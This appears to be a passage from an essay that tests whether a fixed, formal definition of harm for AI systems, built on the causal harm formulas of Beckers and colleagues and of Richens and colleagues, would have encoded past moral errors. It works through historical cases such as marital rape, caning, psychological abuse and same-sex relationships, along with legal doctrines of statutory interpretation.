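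Hart's argument about the evidence was stronger. England changed its law in 1967, and its society did not disintegrate. Devlin's defenders can answer that the law changed only after disapproval had weakened, and that he expected the limits of tolerance to shift. This defence makes his position less alarming, but it also means the supposed harm lasts only as long as people are indignant about it.

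Suppose someone drafting a definition of harm in 1960 had to decide whether it covered two men in their thirties having sex at home in London without anyone else knowing. The answer would have depended on which source the drafter used.

| Source | Verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal law | Forbidden | Both partners are men |
| The American psychiatric manual of 1952 | Harm to the men themselves | Homosexuality is on its list of mental disorders |
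| Devlin, 1959 | Probably forbidden | Public disapproval is still strong |
| The Wolfenden Report, 1957 | Permitted | Both are consenting adults in private |
| Mill with his exclusions, 1859 | Permitted | No identifiable person is hurt |

### Would Mill's principle have given the later answer?

If a drafter in 1859 had frozen only the words "harm to others", many Victorians would still have applied them to sex between men. They believed that it corrupted the young and weakened the nation, which would both be harms if real. A drafter who also froze Mill's exclusions would have protected two consenting men in London.

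The same drafter would not have protected two men in Delhi. Mill, who spent most of his career working for the East India Company, wrote that his principle did not apply to "backward states of society". The British were then drawing up the Indian penal code of 1860, which punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison. Freezing Mill's principle in full would also have frozen his judgment about which peoples deserved liberty.

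Another difficulty is that Mill did not keep to one definition of harm, as Harcourt points out. Mill started with harm, moved to injury to a person's interests, and ended with interests that the law or common understanding should treat as rights. In 1859 nobody had a recognised right to stop his neighbours from having sex, so this last version also permits same-sex relationships. But English law gave a wife no right to refuse sex with her husband. A drafter who took the list of rights from the law of that year would have correctly not counted same-sex relationships as harm, but would have failed to count rape within marriage.

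Harcourt's main objection is that people can claim that nearly anything causes harm. In the 1960s, defenders of laws on sex, drink and drugs mostly argued from morality, and Mill's principle was a good answer to them. By the 1990s they had switched to arguing from harm. Residents of Chicago voted to close bars because of their effect on the neighbourhood. In the mid-1980s, officials in San Francisco and New York moved to close gay bathhouses because of AIDS. Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, warned that certain sexual behaviour could kill, rather than calling the men immoral.

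Under the harm principle, nothing can be prohibited unless it causes harm. A serious claim of harm is enough to meet this threshold, and the principle gives no method for weighing that harm against others. Harcourt thinks the principle's collapse may even be useful, because people will have to compare harms openly.

Holtug (2002) also argues that the harm principle fails to protect liberty if any negative effect on a person counts as harm. He considers narrower definitions, including some that build in moral judgments, and finds none plausible. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, complain that writers switch between at least two principles. Roughly, one lets the state forbid only conduct that is itself harmful, while the other lets it forbid any conduct whose prohibition would prevent harm somewhere, which gives it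 far more scope.

Harcourt's objection is strong against the bare word "harm" but weaker against Mill's full text, which already excludes disgust and vague damage to society. Unlike those, AIDS was killing identifiable people, and a sensible definition of harm had to count their deaths. But it was unclear whether closing bathhouses would save lives or just move the risk elsewhere, and a definition of harm cannot settle that question about consequences.

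Cane argues in *Taking Law Seriously* that a focus on criminal law, particularly sexual offences, constrained the debate between Hart and Devlin. Mill and Hart were asking when the state may punish people. A rule that an AI system must never harm a human is wider, because it also covers harm that people consent to. A drafter in 1960 could have accepted all of *On Liberty* and still told the system to refuse to help with same-sex relationships, on the ground that doctors considered homosexuality an illness.

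### How the verdict changed

Parliament took ten years to act on the Wolfenden Report. The Sexual Offences Act 1967 legalised sex between two men in England and Wales if both were at least 21 and nobody else was present. It did not apply to the armed forces. Several of its supporters had come to oppose punishing homosexuality but still described it as a misfortune. They argued that prison did no good and that the old law mainly helped blackmailers. Until 2004, gross indecency remained an offence in circumstances the Act did not cover.

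The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a disorder from its first manual in 1952 until 1973. Much of the evidence for this view came from psychiatric patients and prisoners, who were unlikely to be typical of gay people. Larzelere found the same kind of selection problem in studies of spanking. The psychologist Evelyn Hooker avoided this problem in a study published in 1957 by giving personality tests to 30 gay men who were not in treatment and 30 heterosexual men of similar age, intelligence and education. Experts who read the results without knowing the men's sexual orientation could not tell the two groups apart.

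Gay activists disrupted the association's meetings from 1970 and demanded a hearing. Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who worked on the manual, then proposed that it include only conditions that regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function socially. Homosexuality by itself did neither, and the board voted in December 1973 to remove it. Opponents forced a ballot of the members, who backed the board with 58% of the vote.

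Critics have said ever since that doctors should not settle a diagnosis by voting. That is a fair objection to the procedure, but the earlier listing had not rested on better evidence. Spitzer's test also needs careful use. Many gay men in 1950 were surely distressed, but fear of prison, blackmail and rejection by their families could explain much of their distress. Bentham had noticed in 1785 that public hatred was itself a severe punishment.

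Northern Ireland kept the Acts of 1861 and 1885 after England changed its law. In January 1976, police searched the Belfast home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk, took his letters and diaries, and questioned him for more than four hours about his sex life. Nobody prosecuted him, but he complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The government argued that the law protected morals in a more religious society. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the judges decided by fifteen to four that the law violated his right to respect for private life. The court accepted that some people in Northern Ireland would be shocked or offended by what others did in private, but held that this alone could not justify criminal penalties when only consenting adults were involved.

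The US Supreme Court at first accepted voters' moral disapproval as a sufficient reason to criminalise sex between men. In 1982 a police officer entered Michael Hardwick's bedroom in Atlanta and found him having sex with another man. Georgia's sodomy law allowed up to twenty years in prison, and the Court upheld the law by five to four in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986). In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Burger cited the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who had ranked sodomy as worse than rape. Two centuries earlier, Bentham had mocked Blackstone for classing sodomy as an offence against somebody's security without explaining whose security it threatened.

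The Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* seventeen years later, in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). It voted six to three to throw out the convictions of two men arrested in a Houston apartment. Justice Kennedy wrote that *Bowers* had been wrong when it was decided. He stressed that the case involved no minors, coercion or injury. These criteria are close to Mill's conditions, though Kennedy didn't cite Mill. Justice Scalia wrote in dissent that if moral disapproval was not enough to justify a law, many other laws on sexual morality would fall too.

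Indian courts changed the law on gay sex three times in nine years. In 2009 the Delhi High Court ruled that the colonial-era ban could not apply to consenting adults in private. Both sides had argued from harm. The home ministry defended the ban partly on public health grounds, while the government's own AIDS agency said it drove men away from treatment and helped the virus spread. In 2013 two Supreme Court judges restored the ban. They thought it affected only a "minuscule fraction" of the population and that Parliament should decide. In 2018 five judges of the same court unanimously reversed that ruling, reasoning that a minority's rights cannot depend on its size or on majority opinion.

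India's new penal code, which took effect in July 2024, left out what remained of Section 377, which had once wrongly treated consensual gay sex as a harm. But the section had also been men's main legal protection against rape by other men, because Indian rape law covers only female victims, so removing it left a real harm largely uncovered.

### What the public thought

People in Britain became less accepting of same-sex relationships in the mid-1980s, then much more accepting over the following decades. In 1983, 17% of people in the British Social Attitudes survey thought sex between adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all". The figure fell to 11% in 1987, at the height of public alarm about AIDS, before rising to 67% in 2022. A drafter who froze majority opinion in 1987 would have fixed a harsher answer than one who did so in 1983.

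The American figures show a similar dip. In Gallup's polls, 43% of Americans said in 1977 that gay sex between consenting adults should be legal, but only about a third did in 1986, the year of *Bowers*. Since 2001, Gallup has also asked whether gay and lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The share who said yes rose from 40% that year to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64%, where it remained in 2025. It is too early to tell whether that drop is a pause or a reversal.

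Acceptance of homosexuality varies widely between countries. When the Pew Research Center asked in 2019 whether society should accept homosexuality, 94% of Swedes said yes, compared with 37% of Indians and 7% of Nigerians.

### New bans since 2023

About 65 countries, a third of the world's total, still criminalize sex between consenting adults of the same sex. Courts or parliaments removed such laws in Mauritius (2023), Dominica and Namibia (2024), and Saint Lucia (2025). Over the same period, several other governments introduced such laws or made them harsher.

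Uganda already punished gay sex with up to life in prison under a colonial law when it enacted the Anti-Homosexuality Act in May 2023. The act added up to twenty years for "promoting" homosexuality and the death penalty for an aggravated form. The aggravated offence covers sex with children, which almost everyone considers harmful, but it also covers consenting adults who are convicted more than once. Supporters said the law would protect children and the family. Uganda's Constitutional Court upheld most of it in April 2024.

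Mali and Burkina Faso, both former French colonies, had never banned gay sex between adults. Mali's military government banned it in a new penal code in late 2024, and Burkina Faso's unelected assembly followed in September 2025, with sentences of two to five years. A definition of harm copied from Malian law in 1990 would not have counted gay sex between adults as a harm. Most Europeans now accept that view, but Mali's rulers would now regard it as out of date.

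Trinidad and Tobago's constitution contains something close to a frozen definition. A "savings clause" prevents judges from striking down laws that already existed when the constitution took effect in 1976, even if those laws violate the rights it guarantees. In 2018 a High Court judge nevertheless struck down the ban on buggery in a case brought by Jason Jones, a gay activist. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal restored the offence by two votes to one because the savings clause protected it, though the judges cut the maximum sentence from twenty-five years to five. Parliament can still repeal the ban. Jones has appealed to the Privy Council in London, the country's highest court.

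## Which part of a formal definition would have carried the error?

With Victorian inputs, the causal definition of harm proposed by Beckers and colleagues would have given the Victorian answer in each of the four cases. With modern inputs it gives the modern answer. The formula stays the same:

$$\text{harm} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o')) - u(o)\bigr).$$

As before, $d$ is the default utility, $u(o)$ is the person's actual utility, and $u(o')$ is their utility under an alternative act. For each case, we can ask which input was wrong. The scores below are invented for illustration, and Beckers and colleagues do not discuss these cases.

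### Marriage: the default

Suppose a wife refuses sex. Her well-being is 0.8 if her husband accepts this and 0.3 if he forces her. A drafter in 1860 who followed Hale would have seen nothing abnormal in his forcing her and set a wife's default at 0.3, which makes the harm 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A modern drafter sets the default at 0.8 and finds a harm of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

The Victorian drafter doesn't have to deny that force leaves the wife worse off, because the model includes the gap between 0.3 and 0.8. With the default set low, the husband's restraint counts as a favour. Beckers and colleagues use the example of Batman, who thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he wasn't entitled to expect them, so Batman didn't harm him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default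 would include the clubs and Batman would have harmed him. The wife's legal position in 1860 was like Robin's in the first case, because the law gave her no right to refuse sex.

A default between those two values gives an intermediate harm, such as 0.2 for a default of 0.5. In 1949, an English judge held that a separation order ended a wife's consent, which effectively raised the default for wives with such orders and left it unchanged for the rest.

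The error could also have been in how the model described outcomes. If a drafter accepted Hale's theory that a wife consents to sex once and for all when she marries, the model might record only that a couple had sex. Forced and willing sex would then get the same score, even with a higher default.

### Psychological abuse: the outcome variables

A man telephones a woman in silence every night until she becomes severely depressed. If a definition drafted in 1960 had an outcome variable that covered only injuries to skin, flesh and bone, her score would be 0.9 whether or not he called. There would be no harm under any default, since even $d = 1$ gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If the outcome variable also covered her state of mind, the calls would lower her score to 0.4, and with a default of 0.9 the harm would be 0.5.

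Beckers and colleagues show how a model can omit an injury in this way. Veronica pulls Betty from a river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the model contains only two outcomes, drowned and saved, the rescue harms nobody, because the broken arm does not appear in it. If the model adds a third outcome, saved with an unbroken arm, and an act that would have led to it, whether the rescue harms Betty depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues say that users of their definition will need guidelines for choosing variables and defaults, but leave writing them to others.

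Drafters also have a computational reason to leave things out of a model. The time needed to decide whether an act caused harm under this definition can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in practice, because they think most models will have few variables with few values. They may be right, but a drafter who keeps the model small has to decide which effects on people to leave out, and in 1960 effects on the mind would have been an obvious choice.

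A drafter can also record an effect but give it no weight, as the English criminal courts did with fear and distress. In this model, a terrified woman without a diagnosis would still score 0.9.

### Hitting a child: the causal beliefs

Suppose a father in 1860 canes his son for lying. Without the caning, the boy's lifetime well-being would be 0.5. The pain lowers it by 0.1, but the father believes the caning also improves the boy's character, which would raise it by 0.3. If he is right, the boy ends up at 0.7, and with a default of 0.5 there is no harm under the model, and even a benefit. If the caning does nothing for the boy's character, he ends up at 0.4 and the harm is 0.1. Evidence of lasting damage would raise the estimate of harm.

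Suppose instead that the drafter chose a high default, 0.8, and treated character as a separate step between the caning and the outcome. The definition allows us to remove the caning while keeping the improved character, which gives 0.8. The caning then counts as a harm of 0.1 even on the father's beliefs. But it would not be what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm, which also requires that the alternative act would not actually have led to something worse. The father believes that not caning would have, since an uncaned boy reaches only 0.5. He could then argue that the caning was justified, much as the maker of the self-driving car could defend steering into the fence.

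The default can be wrong here too. If fathers commonly cane their sons, a drafter who follows custom might set a boy's default at 0.4. Correcting the belief about character lowers his score from 0.7 to 0.4. That equals the default, so the formula still returns no harm.

### Same-sex relationships: whose losses count

Two men live together as a couple. A drafter following Devlin's argument might score the well-being of society as if it were one person. Society scores 0.6 if the men stay apart, and the default is also 0.6. The drafter subtracts 0.2 for the relationship's supposed damage to society's morals, which lowers the score to 0.4 and makes the harm 0.2. Without that term, the score is 0.6 and there is no harm.

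A more careful drafter would count people instead of "society". In their later paper, Beckers and colleagues list the people whose harms count, work out the harm to each and add up the results. They point out that under simple addition, if a moderate headache is a harm at all, enough headaches outweigh one person's early death. The same problem arises with disgust. If a ban on the relationship harms each of the two men by 0.5, and allowing it harms each of 20,000 disgusted people by 0.0001, the totals are 1 and 2, so adding up the harms favours the ban.

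Beckers and colleagues propose a penalty for any policy that harms an identifiable group much more than it harms the average person. If the penalty is 5 and applies when a group's average harm exceeds the general average by more than 0.1, the ban scores 6 and allowing the relationship scores 2, so the drafter should allow it.

Under this proposal the drafter has to name the protected groups in advance, and hardly anyone in 1860 would have named gay men. But Beckers and colleagues also suggest protecting every group of up to five people, which would have covered the couple without anyone having to name them. This is the most useful protection in either paper against this kind of error, but it is limited because most criminal laws fall heavily on a few people. Jailing a burglar harms him far more than the average person, but letting burglars go does the same to their victims. When every policy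 is penalized, the drafter has to go back to adding up harms.

The table sets out where each error sits.

| Case | Correction | Harm before | Harm after | Main location of the error | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape in marriage | Default rises from 0.3 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | Default | Outcomes that ignore her refusal |
| Psychological abuse | Score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 once the mind counts | 0 | 0.5 | Outcome variables | No weight given to distress |
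| Caning a child | Score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | Causal beliefs | Default set by custom |
| Same-sex relationship | Score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | Whose losses count | False beliefs about its effects |

### What a better world model could repair

In the framework Dalrymple and colleagues propose, developers could keep improving the world model while the specification stays frozen. Whether this would have helped depends on which of the two contained the error.

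A replaceable world model would have helped most with the caning. "Caning improves character" is a claim about cause and effect, so it belongs in the world model. Developers can replace it when better studies arrive, and the frozen specification will then start to return a harm of 0.1. But if the drafter had also frozen a default of 0.4, the specification would return a harm only if a study found lasting damage that took the boy below 0.4.

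A better world model would have fixed about half of the problem with same-sex relationships. It would have corrected false beliefs, such as that gay men corrupt the young or that tolerance makes societies fall apart, but the disgust people felt was real. An accurate model of Britain in 1987 would have predicted a great deal of disgust, and a specification that counted disgust as a loss would have kept classifying these relationships as harmful until people stopped feeling it.

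A definition that omits psychological abuse is harder to repair this way. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the world model must describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. A specification that mentions only bodily injury therefore gives developers no reason to model the mind, and if they model it anyway, the specification does not use the result. Better medical knowledge would still identify harm in some cases where fear causes a physical injury, such as Mary Coultas's miscarriage, but not in the case of a woman whose only injury is depression.

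In the marital rape case, the mistake is the default itself, and new facts could have only a limited effect. If studies showed that rape by a husband leaves a wife at 0.1 instead of 0.3, a frozen default of 0.3 would give a harm of 0.2, which counts only the part of her injury that the drafter had not expected.

Dalrymple and colleagues' description of the default as the "expected or 'normal' utility" in a situation suggests a possible way round this. A drafter could treat what is normal as a fact, put it in the world model and let surveys update it. The default for wives would then rise as husbands behaved better. But the system would count ignoring a wife's refusal as harm only once such behaviour had become unusual.

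### A default action instead of a default utility

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action $\bar a$ instead of the actual one, $a$. In simplified form,

$$\text{harm} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\ U(\bar a) - U(a)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen.

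Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1. With "no treatment" as the default action, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, since half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

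Beckers and colleagues get 16% and 20% for the same treatments. They compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and take being cured as the default. They also object that if "no treatment" is the default action, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues don't require that default action for every question. In another of their examples, a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment and the patient dies. The default action in that case is to give the treatment, so the doctor's failure counts as harm.

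In the case of marriage, the calculated harm again depends on the default action. If the default is to accept a wife's refusal, the harm of forcing her is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the default is to exercise what Hale thought were a husband's rights, the calculation compares the act with itself and the harm is 0. The harm of a schoolmaster's caning is also 0 if the default is the customary caning. Richens and colleagues say that a default action is only a baseline for comparison and need not be harmless or right. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a specification built on the definition would still permit the caning.

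One advantage of using a default action in these cases is that the definition does not need a threshold of normal well-being. Richens and colleagues point out that someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot seems to harm the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

The other advantage of the definition Richens and colleagues propose is that it doesn't have to count bystanders as doing harm. In one of their counterexamples, Alice does not give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve robs him, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The causal definition counts the robbery as a harm only if the default is above Bob's situation afterwards. But Alice could have prevented the robbery, so by that definition she harmed Bob too. The same thing happens if we correct the default in marriage. If a wife's default is 0.8, a neighbour who hears her shouting and could have stopped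 her husband also harms her by 0.5. The neighbour may well deserve blame, but few people would say he did the same thing to her as her husband did. Under the proposed definition, the neighbour's default action can be to stay at home, in which case he does 0 harm.

Neither advantage corrects errors in the other three inputs. If the utility function leaves out mental suffering, the silent calls still score 0.9 against 0.9, so they count as harmless. If caning builds character in the model, its harm is still 0.5 − 0.7, which counts as 0. And if society is on the list of those who can be harmed, two men living together still count as harming it by 0.2.

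### Would the advice on defaults have helped in 1860?

Neither group offers a method for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues say that too many factors matter for a general recipe, and in their later paper they leave those factors to future empirical and philosophical research. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner, much as a medical researcher chooses what to compare a drug with. But both groups give reasons for the defaults they choose in their examples, so we can apply those reasons to a wife in 1860.

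| Basis for the default | Example in the papers | What it suggests for a wife in 1860 | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom | Tips for waiters | Wives submit | 0 |
| Entitlement | Golf clubs | She has no right to refuse | 0 |
| What the person is used to | Long-term medication | Depends on her husband so far | 0 to 0.5 |
| Professional guidelines | A standard treatment | Legal textbooks follow Hale | 0 |
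| Good health | A patient who needs surgery | Depends on whether health includes the mind | Unclear |
| Doing nothing | Giving no treatment | He leaves her alone | 0.5 |

The answer in the third row is the most disturbing. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who can take a drug that keeps him stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation that will probably cure him but could kill him. If he regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, the default utility is 1 and the drug harms him by 0.5. If he has grown used to the drug over years, they think a default of 0.5 is reasonable, and the drug no longer harms him. This makes sense for a patient who declines a dangerous operation because his life is tolerable. But for a wife whose husband has raped her for ten years, the same reasoning would mean that the first rape harmed her by 0.5 and the latest did not harm her. Beckers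 and colleagues would surely reject that result, since they say that anyone who claims or denies harm must justify the default, but they give no rule that excludes it.

The last row does best. A conventional Victorian could have answered "What if he had done nothing?" correctly without any view about what a wife may expect. But comparing an act with doing nothing fails when the injury is a failure to act. Mrs Yemshaw said that her husband gave her no housekeeping money. Under this comparison that is no harm, and a drafter who wants to count it as harm has to decide what husbands owe their wives. Richens and colleagues reject a single default for every situation for this sort of reason. But once drafters may vary the default, a Victorian drafter can choose Hale's default.

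If everyone's default utility were set at 1, no group's default could be too low, and the harm would be the whole gap between what happened and the best available alternative. But a man who did not give his wife a present would then have harmed her, which is the result that Beckers and colleagues introduced the default to prevent. The change also would not help the two men, because $\min(1, 0.6) - 0.4$ is still 0.2.

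Neither paper gives much attention to whose expectations to use. A drafter in 1860 who asked judges what a wife could normally expect would have written 0.3. If the drafter had asked the campaigner Lucy Stone, the figure would probably have been much closer to 0.8.

### Why the errors would have passed verification

The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe only computes the score that the specification $\psi$ gives a system. It has nothing to compare $\psi$ with, so it cannot detect an error in it.

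Let $\psi$ be 1 minus the probability that the system's actions cause harm, and suppose the system must score at least 0.999. A husband asks it how to have sex with his wife although she refuses, and the system tells him. The world model correctly predicts that she will end up at 0.3. The frozen default is also 0.3, so the probability of harm is 0 and $\psi = 1$. The system passes, and the proof contains no mistake. A system that helps a man make silent phone calls passes because its specification leaves out the mind, and one that recommends caning passes because its world model predicts that caning will improve character.

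The verifier makes the opposite mistake with same-sex relationships. It fails a system that introduces the two men, because the specification counts a harm of 0.2, and passes a system that refuses to introduce them.

Stronger verification would not have changed any of these results. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which produces a proof short enough for people to read and check. A lawyer checking such a proof in 1860 would have agreed with its statement that 0.3 is not less than 0.3.

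They also suggest monitoring a system while it runs and disabling it if its world model seems to be wrong. This could have caught the caning, because the boys' characters would not have improved as predicted. It would not have caught the advice to the husband, because the prediction behind that advice came true.

One promising suggestion for this problem is to have AI systems look for cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. If one drafter in 1860 had worked from Hale and another from Stone, rape in marriage would have come up almost immediately. Someone would then have had to choose between the drafts, and in Britain that would probably have been a Parliament of men, elected by men.

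## Can the words stay fixed while what they cover changes?

An English statute has used the words "bodily harm" since 1861, and in 1997 judges applied them to depression. Someone who wants a permanent definition of harm might hope to do the same by fixing a few general words and leaving later readers to work out what they cover. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about how old words come to cover new things, and about when judges may apply them that way.

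### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher and mathematician, gave one explanation of why definitions don't cover every case. In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert traces the term "open texture" to a 1945 paper by Waismann. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) calls the English term an arbitrary translation of his German one, which means "porosity of concepts".

*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) says that a predicate $P$ has open texture if there could be an object $a$ for which neither the established use of $P$ nor the facts about $a$ settle whether $P$ applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Nothing English speakers have said or done so far settles whether it would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. He thought the same could happen with "gold" if someone found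 a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't remove open texture this way, because they don't know in advance where the gap will appear. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from a philosophical dictionary. "Mother" seemed clear until doctors made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child.

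Not everyone accepts Waismann's account. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that he fails to separate questions about meaning from questions about what we know. Many philosophers also think that "gold" refers to whatever has a certain atomic structure, so scientists can discover whether the strange metal is gold. If "harm" worked like that, later generations could discover what it had covered all along. Bodily harm partly works this way, since doctors discovered that depression involves the brain, but no discovery required the judges to leave out ordinary fear.

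According to Shapiro and Roberts, when an unexpected case turns up, speakers can decide whether the word covers it, let the word take on several meanings, or coin new terms. People in Britain did all three with psychological abuse. Judges decided that "bodily harm" included psychiatric illness, "violence" acquired a wider meaning in housing law than it had elsewhere, and legislators coined "controlling or coercive behaviour".

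H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher who argued with Devlin, brought open texture into legal theory. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why the people who wrote the rule may have left this open. They could not foresee every combination of facts, and so they had never decided how much quiet to give up for children's fun. Someone has to make that choice when the toy car arrives. Hart accepted that lawyers could fix a general word's meaning so rigidly that it applied identically in every case, but he thought this meant "blindly prejudging" cases that nobody had imagined.

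Open texture, the possibility that a word will meet cases its users did not foresee, explains only part of the history of harm. Rape in marriage, caning and sex between men were all familiar in 1860, and drafters had considered them and given answers that most people in Britain now reject. Only psychiatric injury looks much like an unforeseen case, such as Waismann's example of a cat that grows to a gigantic size.

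### Disputes about familiar cases

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie described words, such as art, democracy and social justice, that people keep disputing even when they understand them perfectly well. Such a word expresses a value judgment about something complex, so people can weigh the parts of that thing differently and modify their view as circumstances change. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

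Harm meets most of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. It expresses a negative judgment, and it combines pain, lost abilities, lost freedom and humiliation. But Gallie also required the rival uses to descend from an example that everyone accepts as authoritative. The nearest equivalent for harm is probably something like a broken leg, which doesn't help much in deciding whether a slap is harm. If harm is contested in his sense, a drafter can't end the dispute with a better definition, because any definition will be one side's position. Particular disputes do end, though. Few people in Britain still argue that a husband who forces sex on his wife does her no harm.

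Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, distinguished a concept from a conception of it. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly and has some examples in mind. If his children later persuade him that one of those examples was wrong, he can say that his instruction has not changed, because he asked them to be fair, not to follow his own theory of fairness. Fairness is the concept, and his theory is one conception of it. Dworkin argued that judges should read the American constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment the same way. The framers accepted the death penalty, but the wording they chose requires judges to ask what is really cruel.

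On this view, a drafter in 1860 and another in 2026 could both write "never harm anyone" and give the same instruction, even though the first thought it allowed caning. The difficulty is that a verifier can't check anything until someone has specified what counts as unfair, while a father can wait for his children to argue with him.

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, makes a related distinction in *Living Originalism* (2011). Originalists hold that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it. Balkin agrees, but separates that meaning from the results people expected from it. In 1868 Americans adopted an amendment that guarantees every person "the equal protection of the laws". Most of them expected wives to remain under their husbands' legal authority. Balkin thinks judges must follow the words, which contain no exception for wives, rather than that expectation.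 He adds that texts differ in how much they leave for later readers to decide. A rule that the president must be at least 35, for example, leaves them almost nothing to decide.

Critics reply that a text's original meaning may constrain judges very little if they can discard expected results whenever the text uses general words. This objection is serious for a constitution and even more serious for a specification meant to constrain.

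### "Always speaking"

British judges have a doctrine on whether the same words can come to cover new things. The clearest recent statement of it is by Hamblen and Burrows (2023) in *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v HMRC*, a Supreme Court tax case. Newspapers were exempt from value added tax, a sales tax. Between 2010 and 2016 News Corp also sold digital editions of *The Times*, *The Sun* and their Sunday papers, and it claimed the exemption for them.

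As a general rule, a statute is "always speaking", which means judges should interpret it in light of later changes in technology, science, social attitudes and law, whether or not Parliament could have foreseen them. The exception is a provision whose words, context and purpose clearly require what Hamblen and Burrows call a "historic or frozen interpretation".

To decide whether old words cover new facts, they used a test that Lord Wilberforce had set out in 1981:

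- The words may cover the new facts if these belong to the same "genus", or general kind, as the facts Parliament was dealing with.
- They may also do so if the statute has a clear purpose that judges can fulfil only by extending it.
- Judges should be more reluctant if Parliament meant the statute to be restrictive, and much more so if the new facts are "different in kind or dimension".
- They must not fill gaps by guessing what Parliament would have done.

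The judges ruled unanimously against News Corp, even though it had a good argument. The exemption existed to promote literacy and informed debate, and a tribunal had found that readers regarded the digital editions as fundamentally the same as the printed ones. But in 1975 people understood a newspaper as a printed object that they could read without a separate device. European law also forbade Britain to extend the exemption beyond what it covered on 31 December 1975, so in this case the judges were applying something close to an official freeze.

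Even so, Hamblen and Burrows accepted that the exemption covered newspapers with colour photographs and those produced by computer. They thought it would probably cover news printed on a paper substitute too. So although the word "newspapers" stayed fixed, someone still had to decide which changes mattered. On the same facts, the first tribunal rejected News Corp's claim, a second accepted it, and the Court of Appeal rejected it. The government extended the exemption to digital editions in May 2020.

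Lord Leggatt agreed with the result in *News Corp* but thought the general rule too broad to be useful. He distinguished four kinds of change:

| What has changed | What judges should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a word | Keep the old meaning | A law of 1487 required a jury of "twelve sad men", when "sad" meant sober |
| Social values | Normally apply current values | "Reasonable", "cruel", "obscene" |
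| Scientific knowledge | Normally apply current knowledge | "Bodily harm" and psychiatric illness |
| Technology | Presume nothing either way | Bicycles and old laws about carriages |

Victorian judges ruled that a bicycle was a carriage under a law against furious driving, which protected the public, but not under a law about road tolls, which were a tax.

Leggatt insisted that a word's application changes but its meaning does not. "Cruel" meant the same in 1689 as it does now, though people apply it to more punishments. He criticised *R v Munks* (1964) for ignoring this. Munks had wired up a window so that his wife got a severe electric shock when she opened it. He was charged with setting an "engine" intended to cause grievous bodily harm. In 1861 "engine" could mean any ingenious device, but the appeal judges used the narrower modern sense, a machine, and quashed his conviction. A change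 in ordinary English had thus reduced the wife's legal protection, although nobody had decided that such a shock was harmless.

Head of Legal's *Is a digital newspaper a newspaper* (2023) describes the "always speaking" rule as the opposite of American originalism. The contrast holds for originalists who follow the expected results, but Leggatt's version of the rule is close to Balkin's originalism. *Applying Laws Across Time* (2024) finds at least four different principles behind the slogan, and distinguishes interpreting a statute in a modern way from straining or "recasting" its words to cover new developments. That line can be hard to draw. In *Yemshaw*, Hale and Brown disagreed about which side of it "violence" fell on.

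Judges still use the doctrine. In November 2025, Smith (2025) ruled in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* on a picture agency's claim about Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. British copyright law restricts importing an "article" that is an infringing copy. According to Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith relied on the "always speaking" principle to hold that an article need not be a physical object. But she also held that the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures and were not an infringing copy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Getty therefore lost the point, and it took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

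### The "living instrument"

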